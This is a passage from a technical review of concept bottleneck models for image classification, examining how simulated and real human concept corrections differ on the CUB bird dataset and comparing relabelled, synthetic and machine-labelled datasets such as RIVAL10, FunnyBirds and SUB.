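A question covers four of the 112 concepts on average, so seven questions replace about 28 values. The program needs only 12 values when it can choose single concepts, but a person may find seven questions about colours and shapes easier to answer than 12 yes-or-no questions.

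When the program corrected all 112 concepts, the error fell to 0%. But the photograph doesn't affect the answer once the program has replaced every concept, so a blank picture with the same labels would give the same result. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images that experts annotated, the error was still about 29% after the program had corrected every concept.

### A black tern with white underparts

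Most of the black terns in CUB have black underparts, but Shin and colleagues point out that some have white ones. If a model is unsure about the underparts of one of these paler birds, a person asked for the colour would look at the photograph and answer "white". A simulated correction would supply "black" instead, because a vote within the species set that label for every black tern.

The program's answer moves the prediction towards the right species because the class predictor has learned that black terns have black underparts. The person's answer is true of the bird but can move the prediction away from the right species. To give the more helpful answer, the person would have to recognise the black tern and know what most black terns in the dataset look like, in which case they wouldn't need the model to name the bird.

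Leaving out hidden parts doesn't solve this problem, because the tern's underparts are in full view. Koh and colleagues call their CUB results optimistic for this reason, and also because the simulated expert never makes a mistake. Shin and colleagues worry about the same procedure on pictures of people. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts occupations from data in which most physicians are white, so the voted labels record being white as a property of physicians. The model could then classify an Asian physician correctly only by getting the person's race wrong.

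### What the simulation measures well

A simulated correction tests whether the class predictor uses a concept value as the training labels define it. A model can fail this test. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on knee X-rays with very little weight on the concept labels, replacing its predicted findings with the true ones slightly increased its error. Its class predictor had evidently learned to use the scores as something other than measures of the named findings.

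The test can also distinguish models that score similarly on other measures. On the knee data, a class predictor with one linear layer gained less from corrections than one with three layers, although the two had similar task and concept accuracy beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference. On both datasets, corrections helped independently trained models most, probably because their class predictors were trained on the same kind of values that the program inserts. For birds, the researchers also trained a joint model whose class predictor received probabilities instead of raw scores. Its initial error was higher than that of the raw-score version (0.224 against 0.199), but corrections helped it more.

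The experiments with added noise showed that errors in the training labels weaken the model's response to corrections. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, this happened on both CUB and AwA2, and with all six rules the researchers tried for choosing concepts.

The knee simulation is also closer to what a person could do, because each X-ray has its own labels, mostly from one radiologist who looked at it. Correcting two findings reduced the error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues take this as a hint that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, but say that careful studies with people are needed to show it.

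### Choosing which question to ask

A person's time is limited, so it makes sense to ask first about the concepts that matter most. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, developed a rule called CooP that gives each concept $i$ a score:

$$\text{score}_i = \alpha\, U_i + \beta\, I_i - \gamma\, q_i .$$

$U_i$ is the model's uncertainty about the concept, $I_i$ is the concept's influence on the prediction, and $q_i$ is the cost of asking. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are tuned on validation images. The program repeatedly asks about the highest-scoring concept, inserts the answer, and recalculates the scores until it has used up its budget.

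The influence compares the current probability of the predicted species $k$ with the average probability after an answer $v$:

$$I_i = \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[p(k \mid c_i = v)\big] - p(k) \,\Big| .$$

Suppose the model gives "crow" a probability of 0.60 and "black wing" a probability of 0.7. A "yes" would raise the probability of "crow" to 0.80, and a "no" would lower it to 0.10. The weighted average is $0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.59$, so the influence is only 0.01, even though a "no" would overturn the prediction. In the paper's formula, changes in opposite directions cancel out, and the uncertainty term has to compensate for this.

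With five questions, CooP was 5–10% more accurate than competing methods on CUB and on two sets of medical X-rays. Chauhan and colleagues imagine the questions being answered by someone who can recognise a wing colour or a bill length but not the species, but in the experiments the answer is always the dataset's label. The cost assigned to a question also doesn't depend on the answer or on earlier questions, so a question about a hidden leg can have the same low cost as one about a visible wing.

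These assumptions matter more for a rule that selects concepts the model is uncertain about. A model may be uncertain because the part is out of sight or the light is poor, and then the person can't see it well either. The program still supplies an answer, so the rule gets credit in the simulation for selecting the questions that a person would find hardest.

### What people answer when they can be unsure

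In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people recruited through the website Prolific to label CUB test photographs. Each person answered all 28 questions about two birds, which gave 4,984 sets of answers. Several concept models had misclassified about half of the photographs, so the sample is harder than CUB as a whole.

Participants selected every answer they found plausible and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. Someone unsure between two bill shapes could give "dagger" 70% and "pointed" 30%. The original CUB workers could give only one certainty score per question, which doesn't show which answers they were hesitating between.

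On average, participants gave probabilities that were too low for unlikely attributes and too high for likely ones. Many answers were exactly 0 or 100, and others clustered at 50, the interface's default. People who labelled the same photograph differed considerably, especially on wing shape and wing pattern. Most participants appeared reasonably well calibrated, but many correct zeros for rare colours such as purple inflate this result. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against averages for the species, so a participant who correctly described an unusual bird could appear to be wrong.

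The researchers then inserted these answers into concept embedding models. To measure the most the answers could help, they used a selection rule with advance access to the correct species and everyone's answers, which always picked the most helpful answer next. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last answers lowered it. While some answers corrected the species prediction, others changed it from right to wrong. Answers about the colour of the upperparts were among those better left out. Training the models on uncertain labels reduced the harm but didn't remove it.

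Collins and colleagues also ran corrections with the original workers' answers, which gives the most direct comparison with the usual simulation. Accuracy was markedly higher when the inserted values combined all the workers' answers for a species than when they came only from the worker who had labelled the photograph. Averaging removes mistakes but also adds information from other birds of the species, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

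The results also depended on how the researchers converted certainty scores such as "probably" into numbers a model could use. Different choices sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. Corrections could be much less useful if the researchers assumed that an unsure worker doubted every possible answer rather than just a few.

### People working with a model

Participants in the Collins study labelled photographs without seeing a model's predictions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* tested people who could see a model's output. In its bird study, 342 participants decided whether each of ten photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two.

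The model used six concepts, three typical of each species, because Ramaswamy and colleagues had found that long lists of concepts are hard for people to use. The relevant parts were visible in every photograph, so participants could check each concept.

Each participant had one of four levels of support. The table gives the percentage of birds that participants classified correctly.

| What participants had | All birds | Birds the model got right |
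|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 73 | 74 |
| Photograph and the model's answer | 79 | 85 |
| The same, plus the six predicted concepts | 82 | 90 |
| The same, and they could change the concepts | 83 | 89 |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, but their advantage over the group that saw only the model's answer was not significant. The model alone was right about 80% of these birds, and even the group that could change concepts did only slightly better. On the birds that the model got wrong, this group scored 60%, whereas the overall figures imply roughly 70% for people without support. This suggests that the model misled some participants, although the study found no significant differences on these birds.

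Participants mostly changed the right concepts, altering 33% of those that differed from the dataset's label and 5% of those that matched it. They were also right more often when they changed at least one concept (88%) than when they changed none (79%). But 30 of the 86 people in this group never changed anything. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly above that of people who saw only the model's answer. The remaining participants may simply have been more motivated. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because leaving out inactive participants made no comparable difference in a parallel study on fraudulent emails.

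Being able to change concepts also raised people's confidence, to a median of 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3 for those without support. Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and the group without support had the most exclusions. The people left in that group were therefore probably unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller.

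A simulation with the same six concepts would have given a perfect score, because the class predictor classified all 59 test photographs of the two species correctly when it received the dataset's labels. The researchers chose concepts whose labels differ between the two sparrows, so any one of the six labels is enough to identify the species. People in the study had to judge the features from the photograph, and they gave their own final answer instead of automatically accepting the model's.

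Some participants may also have corrected a different feature from the one the model had learned. To make the concept names easier to understand, the researchers changed "brown crown" to "crested head" and a colour of the nape (the back of the neck) to "warm-coloured eyebrow". A participant who saw no crest and switched off "crested head" was changing a concept the model had learned from labels for crown colour.

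## Do relabelled, synthetic or machine-labelled datasets do better?

Each proposed repair removes only some of CUB's faults. Datasets of individually labelled photographs avoid copied labels, but their attributes still vary mostly with the class. Generated images can break that link but are somewhat less realistic. Software can label any photograph cheaply, but researchers have often checked its labels against species-level ones, which may be wrong for an individual photograph.

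The simplest fix needs no new dataset, because CUB already contains the workers' answers. Saralajew and colleagues trained models on those answers and gave uncertain ones less weight in the training loss: 1 for "definitely", 0.75 for "probably", 0.4 for "guessing" and 0.1 for "not visible". This uses the visibility record, but each label still comes from a single worker.

### Photographs labelled one at a time

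In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) labelled 26,484 ImageNet photographs with 18 attributes, such as "wheels", "horns", "metallic" and "wet". Their dataset, RIVAL10, has ten classes, including trucks, ships, dogs and frogs. Concept researchers still use it. For example, *Interpretable but Fragile?* uses it alongside CUB.

Mechanical Turk workers judged each photograph for all 18 attributes. In a second round, workers outlined the region showing each attribute that someone had marked. For attributes of the whole object, such as "metallic", the outline covers the whole object.

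The researchers selected workers using a test with 20 photographs. Of the 218 people who took it, 90 reached the required precision and recall of 0.75, and 39 of those went on to label the dataset. On hidden check questions, 81% of the attributes they marked were correct, and they found 84% of those present. The second round covered only attributes that had already been marked, so it could remove wrong marks but not add attributes the first worker had overlooked.

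RIVAL10 fixes the problem of copied labels, so a photograph of a truck whose wheels are out of sight can go without the label "wheels". Its outlines also let researchers test locality more precisely than CUB's part locations, which are single points. Moayeri and colleagues used the object outlines to add noise to either the object or its background. Noise on the object did more harm on average, but noise in the background did more harm for many photographs of ships and birds.

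The attributes still follow the class closely. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists six attributes that each apply to more than 70% of the truck photographs: wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. A truck has about 5.4 attributes on average. A program that recognised trucks and always reported these six, without checking for them, would therefore find at least 78% of the attributes present, and at least 70% of its reports would be correct. These figures aren't far below the workers' 84% and 81%.

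A linear classifier given only the attributes correctly classified 93.3% of the RIVAL10 test photographs. The attributes therefore carry most of the information needed for the task, unlike the CUB workers' answers, which were enough to identify only 37.5% of the birds. But RIVAL10's ten classes are very different and so easy to distinguish, and a network pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on the test photographs.

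The face collection CelebA is larger, with about 200,000 photographs and 40 manually labelled attributes. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues had models predict one attribute, gender, from the other 39. Each photograph has its own labels instead of ones set by a vote within its class, so two women can differ in hair colour or glasses. But some attributes, such as "goatee" and "wearing lipstick", are strongly correlated with gender. Others, such as "attractive" and "big nose", depend on the annotator's opinion, as "soothing" does in SUN. The labels are only yes or no, so they don't distinguish a person without earrings from one whose hair covers their earrings.

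The dataset from *Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (2021) has 620 attributes and includes explicit negative labels, so a researcher can tell whether an attribute was marked absent or never checked. The first step of the collection produced 220,049 positive labels but only 21,799 negative ones. A negative label still doesn't show whether the relevant part of the object was visible.

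### Birds with removable parts

Researchers decide which parts a computer-drawn bird has. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six kinds of wings. These parts can be combined into 2,592 birds, from which the researchers drew 50 at random as their species. A program attaches each species' parts to a plain body and varies the lighting, viewpoint and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images.

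The program records exactly which pixels show each part, so nobody has to label the images. To check that the task was solvable, the researchers had a human expert name the species in the test images, and the expert got 97.4% right.

The program can also redraw the same scene without the beak. A network can react unpredictably to a masked photograph, but Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training set. If several species fit the remaining parts, they trained the network to treat all of them as equally correct.

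They used these images to test methods that explain a prediction by showing which parts of a picture mattered. One of their scores compares the importance that an explanation gives each part with the effect of actually removing it:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho(e_n, d_n).$$

For image $n$, $e_n$ lists the importance of the five parts according to the explanation, and $d_n$ lists how much the model's score for the species falls when each part is removed. The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if the two lists rank the parts in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. A benchmark score of 1 therefore means that the orders match, and 0.5 means that they are unrelated.

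Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods and found that all of them were weak on this kind of correctness. They also examined the patches that ProtoPNet, a prototype network, matches with training pictures. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 showed a part that also appeared in the matching training patch, and about a quarter showed no part of the bird.

None of the 24 combinations was a concept bottleneck model. The dataset would only partly prevent such a model from inferring concepts from the species, because all complete birds of a species have the same parts. On average, fewer than one other species shares both the tail and the wings of a given bird, so a model could often infer the beak from those two parts. A researcher has to remove the beak and check whether the model still predicts it to detect this shortcut.

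The birds look like toys, but using real backgrounds and textured parts hardly affected Hesse and colleagues' results. They still recommend testing explanation methods on natural images as well.

### A blue jay with a yellow crown

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated more realistic images of birds that each have one attribute their species normally lacks, such as a blue jay whose crown is yellow instead of blue.

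In an ordinary photograph of a blue jay, a model can correctly predict "blue crown" from either the crown itself or the species. If only the crown is changed to yellow, the rest of the bird still indicates a blue jay, so a model that relies on the species will still predict "blue crown", while one that relies on the crown will predict "yellow crown".

Image generators tend to resist such combinations. When Bader and colleagues asked the image generator FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated two pictures together, one of the jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. FLUX starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Both pictures began with the same noise, and at each step the researchers adjusted the noise that FLUX predicted for the jay:

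$$\bar{\epsilon}_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\epsilon_i^{\text{jay}} + \epsilon_i^{\text{guide}}\big) & \text{if } \big|\epsilon_i^{\text{jay}} - \epsilon_i^{\text{guide}}\big| \le q_\eta, \\ \epsilon_i^{\text{jay}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $i$ is a position in the picture, and a share $\eta$ of the differences lie below the cut-off $q_\eta$. At first $\eta$ is 1, so the two pictures develop identically. It then falls to 0, so the first picture can become a jay, often keeping the yellow crown. The researchers discard the second picture.

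They selected the images in several stages:

- They kept 33 CUB species for which a bird classifier correctly named all 20 ordinary generated images.
- They kept 45 attributes that InternVL, a model that answers questions about pictures, could identify reliably in CUB photographs.
- They generated 500 images for each pair of species and attribute. InternVL checked whether the new attribute was present, and the researchers kept the 50 images about which it was most confident.
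- People checked 40 images per attribute, and the researchers removed unreliable attributes and pairs.

The final set has 38,400 images covering 768 pairs and 32 attributes. Only 17 of those attributes are among the 112 concepts that CBMs usually learn.

In the human check, SUB's images scored 98.9% on average for showing the intended attribute. For the same 17 attributes in CUB, workers had marked the attribute in only 57.5% of the photographs whose species-level label is "present". The two figures are not directly comparable, because the people checking SUB knew which attribute to look for, while the CUB workers had to choose one from a list. A fairer figure for SUB is 94.0%, the share of images for which volunteers picked the new attribute from a list.

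### How concept models did on SUB

The table gives the results in percent for the 17 shared concepts, next to the accuracy for all concepts on CUB. For people, the CUB figure is the agreement between the workers' answers and the species-level labels.

| Model | Training labels | Concept accuracy on CUB | New attribute reported | Replaced attribute not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Species-level | 96.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 |
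| CBM, joint | Species-level | 96.9 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
| CEM | Species-level | 81.3 | 45.7 | 87.2 |
| A separate CBM for each concept | Species-level | 79.4 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| CBM, independent | Workers' answers | 85.3 | 32.8 | 73.6 |
| CBM, joint | Workers' answers | 86.0 | 27.1 | 67.1 |
| People | – | 82.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

The last two columns need to be read together because a model that always answers "absent" gets 0% and 100%, which is almost exactly what the separate CBMs got. A model that perfectly recognises the original species and looks up its concepts gets 0% in both. The two columns average 46% for the independent CBM trained on species-level labels, 53% for the one trained on the workers' answers, and 95% for people.

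Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer concepts from the species. Their blue jay example supports this, since the CBM predicted exactly the usual attributes of a blue jay despite the yellow crown. But if the models always did this, the independent CBM would have predicted the original attribute in nearly all the altered images, and it did so in only about half. In the others, it may have taken the bird for another species or partly responded to the change.

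Some of the drop may also come from using generated images, because the comparison is with real photographs. Concept scores for generated birds with no attribute replaced would help separate this effect from that of replacing an attribute. The bird classifier recognised all 33 species in ordinary generated images, so generated images aren't generally too strange for a network trained on CUB.

The CEM result is harder to interpret because the model tested on SUB may be a poor example of the method. Its concept accuracy on CUB is only 81.3%, whereas the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained reached about 95%.

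SUB has a practical advantage over FunnyBirds because researchers can use it to test models already trained on CUB. However, it includes only species that FLUX draws well and attributes that InternVL identifies reliably, so the hardest attributes are missing.

### Labels from vision-language models

Researchers can also label the photographs with a vision-language model, which is trained on pictures and text together. Debole and colleagues compared three such models. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a phrase, Grounding DINO draws boxes around things that match a phrase, and LLaVA answers questions about a picture. The table shows how well their labels matched those of three datasets, as precision then recall, in percent.

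| Labelling model | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53 / 58 | 58 / 65 | 32 / 30 |
| Grounding DINO | 97 / 90 | 56 / 54 | 18 / 64 |
| LLaVA | 92 / 66 | 69 / 67 | 13 / 13 |

Shapes3d consists of computer-drawn images of objects with known colours, sizes and shapes. The researchers suggest that these images may be too unlike the pictures the models learned from.

The paper calls the datasets' labels expert annotations, but for CUB it uses the usual 112 species-level labels, which come from Mechanical Turk workers. Grounding DINO's 97% precision against these labels is suspiciously high, because the workers' own answers about individual photographs match them much less well. By the earlier estimate from the agreement figures, those answers have a precision of about 54% and a recall of about 68%. Averaging in the absent concepts, as the paper's measure may do, would raise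 these only to about 73% and 77%.

One possible explanation is that the software had information about the species. Debole and colleagues' question template for LLaVA includes a slot for the image's class, and they modelled the procedure on earlier work with Grounding DINO. Their example question for CelebA doesn't mention a class, but if the questions for CUB did name the species, a model could answer from general information about crows rather than from the photograph, and its labels would have the same fault as those they were meant to replace.

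CLIP's results also benefited from the dataset's own labels, which the researchers used to choose the cut-off above which a CLIP score counts as "present". Someone labelling a new dataset would have no such labels.

Concept models trained on machine labels could classify well even when their concepts were inaccurate. On CUB, a model trained on CLIP's scores had a species F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary CBM. Its concept score was only 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the CBM. The paper calls the concept score the area under the ROC curve, but 0.25 would be far worse than random guessing on that measure. The researchers may have calculated average precision instead, for which chance on CUB is about 0.2.

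SUB provides a standard that doesn't depend on the species. Bader and colleagues had six CLIP-type models choose an attribute from a set of alternatives, such as the possible crown colours. The models chose the new attribute in 39% to 47% of images, compared with 9% for random guessing and 92% for people. They also chose the attribute it replaced two to three times as often as chance, so they too were influenced by what the species normally looks like.

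A language model can also write the list of concepts, but this creates further problems. Debole and colleagues found "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud, melodious song" in published concept lists for CUB. They avoided such entries by using the dataset's own concept names.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reduces the influence of class in another way. A model is given a grid of 25 images and marks those that show a given concept, much as the SUN workers did with grids of 48. The researchers spread the images for each concept across classes expected to show it and classes expected not to, which makes class a less useful clue. They label at most 1,000 images per concept because labelling the whole dataset would take too much computing.

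### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues had already found in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) that CLIP's concept scores often disagree with the datasets' labels. On CUB, CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to every part of its body. They added a small trainable layer to correct the scores, using human concept labels for only a few images per class. The table gives the results in percent.

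| Dataset | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, corrected | Class accuracy, CLIP | Class accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 312 concepts | 24.4 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 81.5 |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | 49.0 | 81.1 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| RIVAL10, 18 concepts | 58.9 | 77.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 |

These concept accuracies can't be the usual share of correct yes-or-no labels, because always answering "absent" would be right about 90% of the time on CUB, which has 28 questions with 312 possible answers in total. The improvement is informative, but the numbers aren't comparable with the 97% of the first CBMs.

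Part of the improvement may come from learning the classes. For images without concept labels, training uses pairs of images from the same class. If $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the concept scores of such a pair, the loss includes

$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(C_i, C_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{m \neq i} e^{\text{sim}(C_i, C_m)/\tau}},$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two lists of scores are, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum covers the other images in the same training batch. The loss is small when images of one class have similar scores and images of other classes have different ones. For two photographs of red-winged blackbirds, it rewards similar scores even if one shows a black male and the other a brown female.

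The human labels used as the standard are assigned by class in two of the three datasets. For CUB, Selvaraj and colleagues cite the labels that Koh and colleagues prepared, and AwA2's labels come from ratings of animals in general. Only RIVAL10 has labels for individual photographs, and it shows the smallest gain, 18.6 points, compared with 39.1 on CUB and 32.1 on AwA2. This would be expected if class patterns account for part of the gain, although CLIP also started from a higher accuracy on RIVAL10.

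### The options compared

The table compares the options by whether each image was judged individually, by a person or a machine, whether the labels record visibility, whether the attributes vary independently of the class, and whether the images are realistic. SUB and CUB complement each other because a model can be trained on CUB's real photographs with the workers' answers and then tested on SUB's unfamiliar combinations.

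| Option | Judged per image? | Visibility recorded? | Attributes varied independently of class? | Realistic images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, species-level labels | No | No, although the original files have it | No | Yes |
| CUB, workers' answers | Yes, by one worker | Yes, as a certainty score | No | Yes |
| AwA2 | No | No | No | Yes |
| RIVAL10 | Yes | Partly: outlines for present attributes only | No | Yes |
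| CelebA | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FunnyBirds | Yes, by the drawing program | Yes, exact pixels for each part | Partly, by removing parts | No |
| SUB | Yes, by software, with human checks on a sample | No | Yes, one attribute at a time | Mostly: generated, but photo-like |
| Photographs labelled by a vision-language model | Yes, unless the model is told the class | Usually not, although Grounding DINO gives locations | No | Yes |
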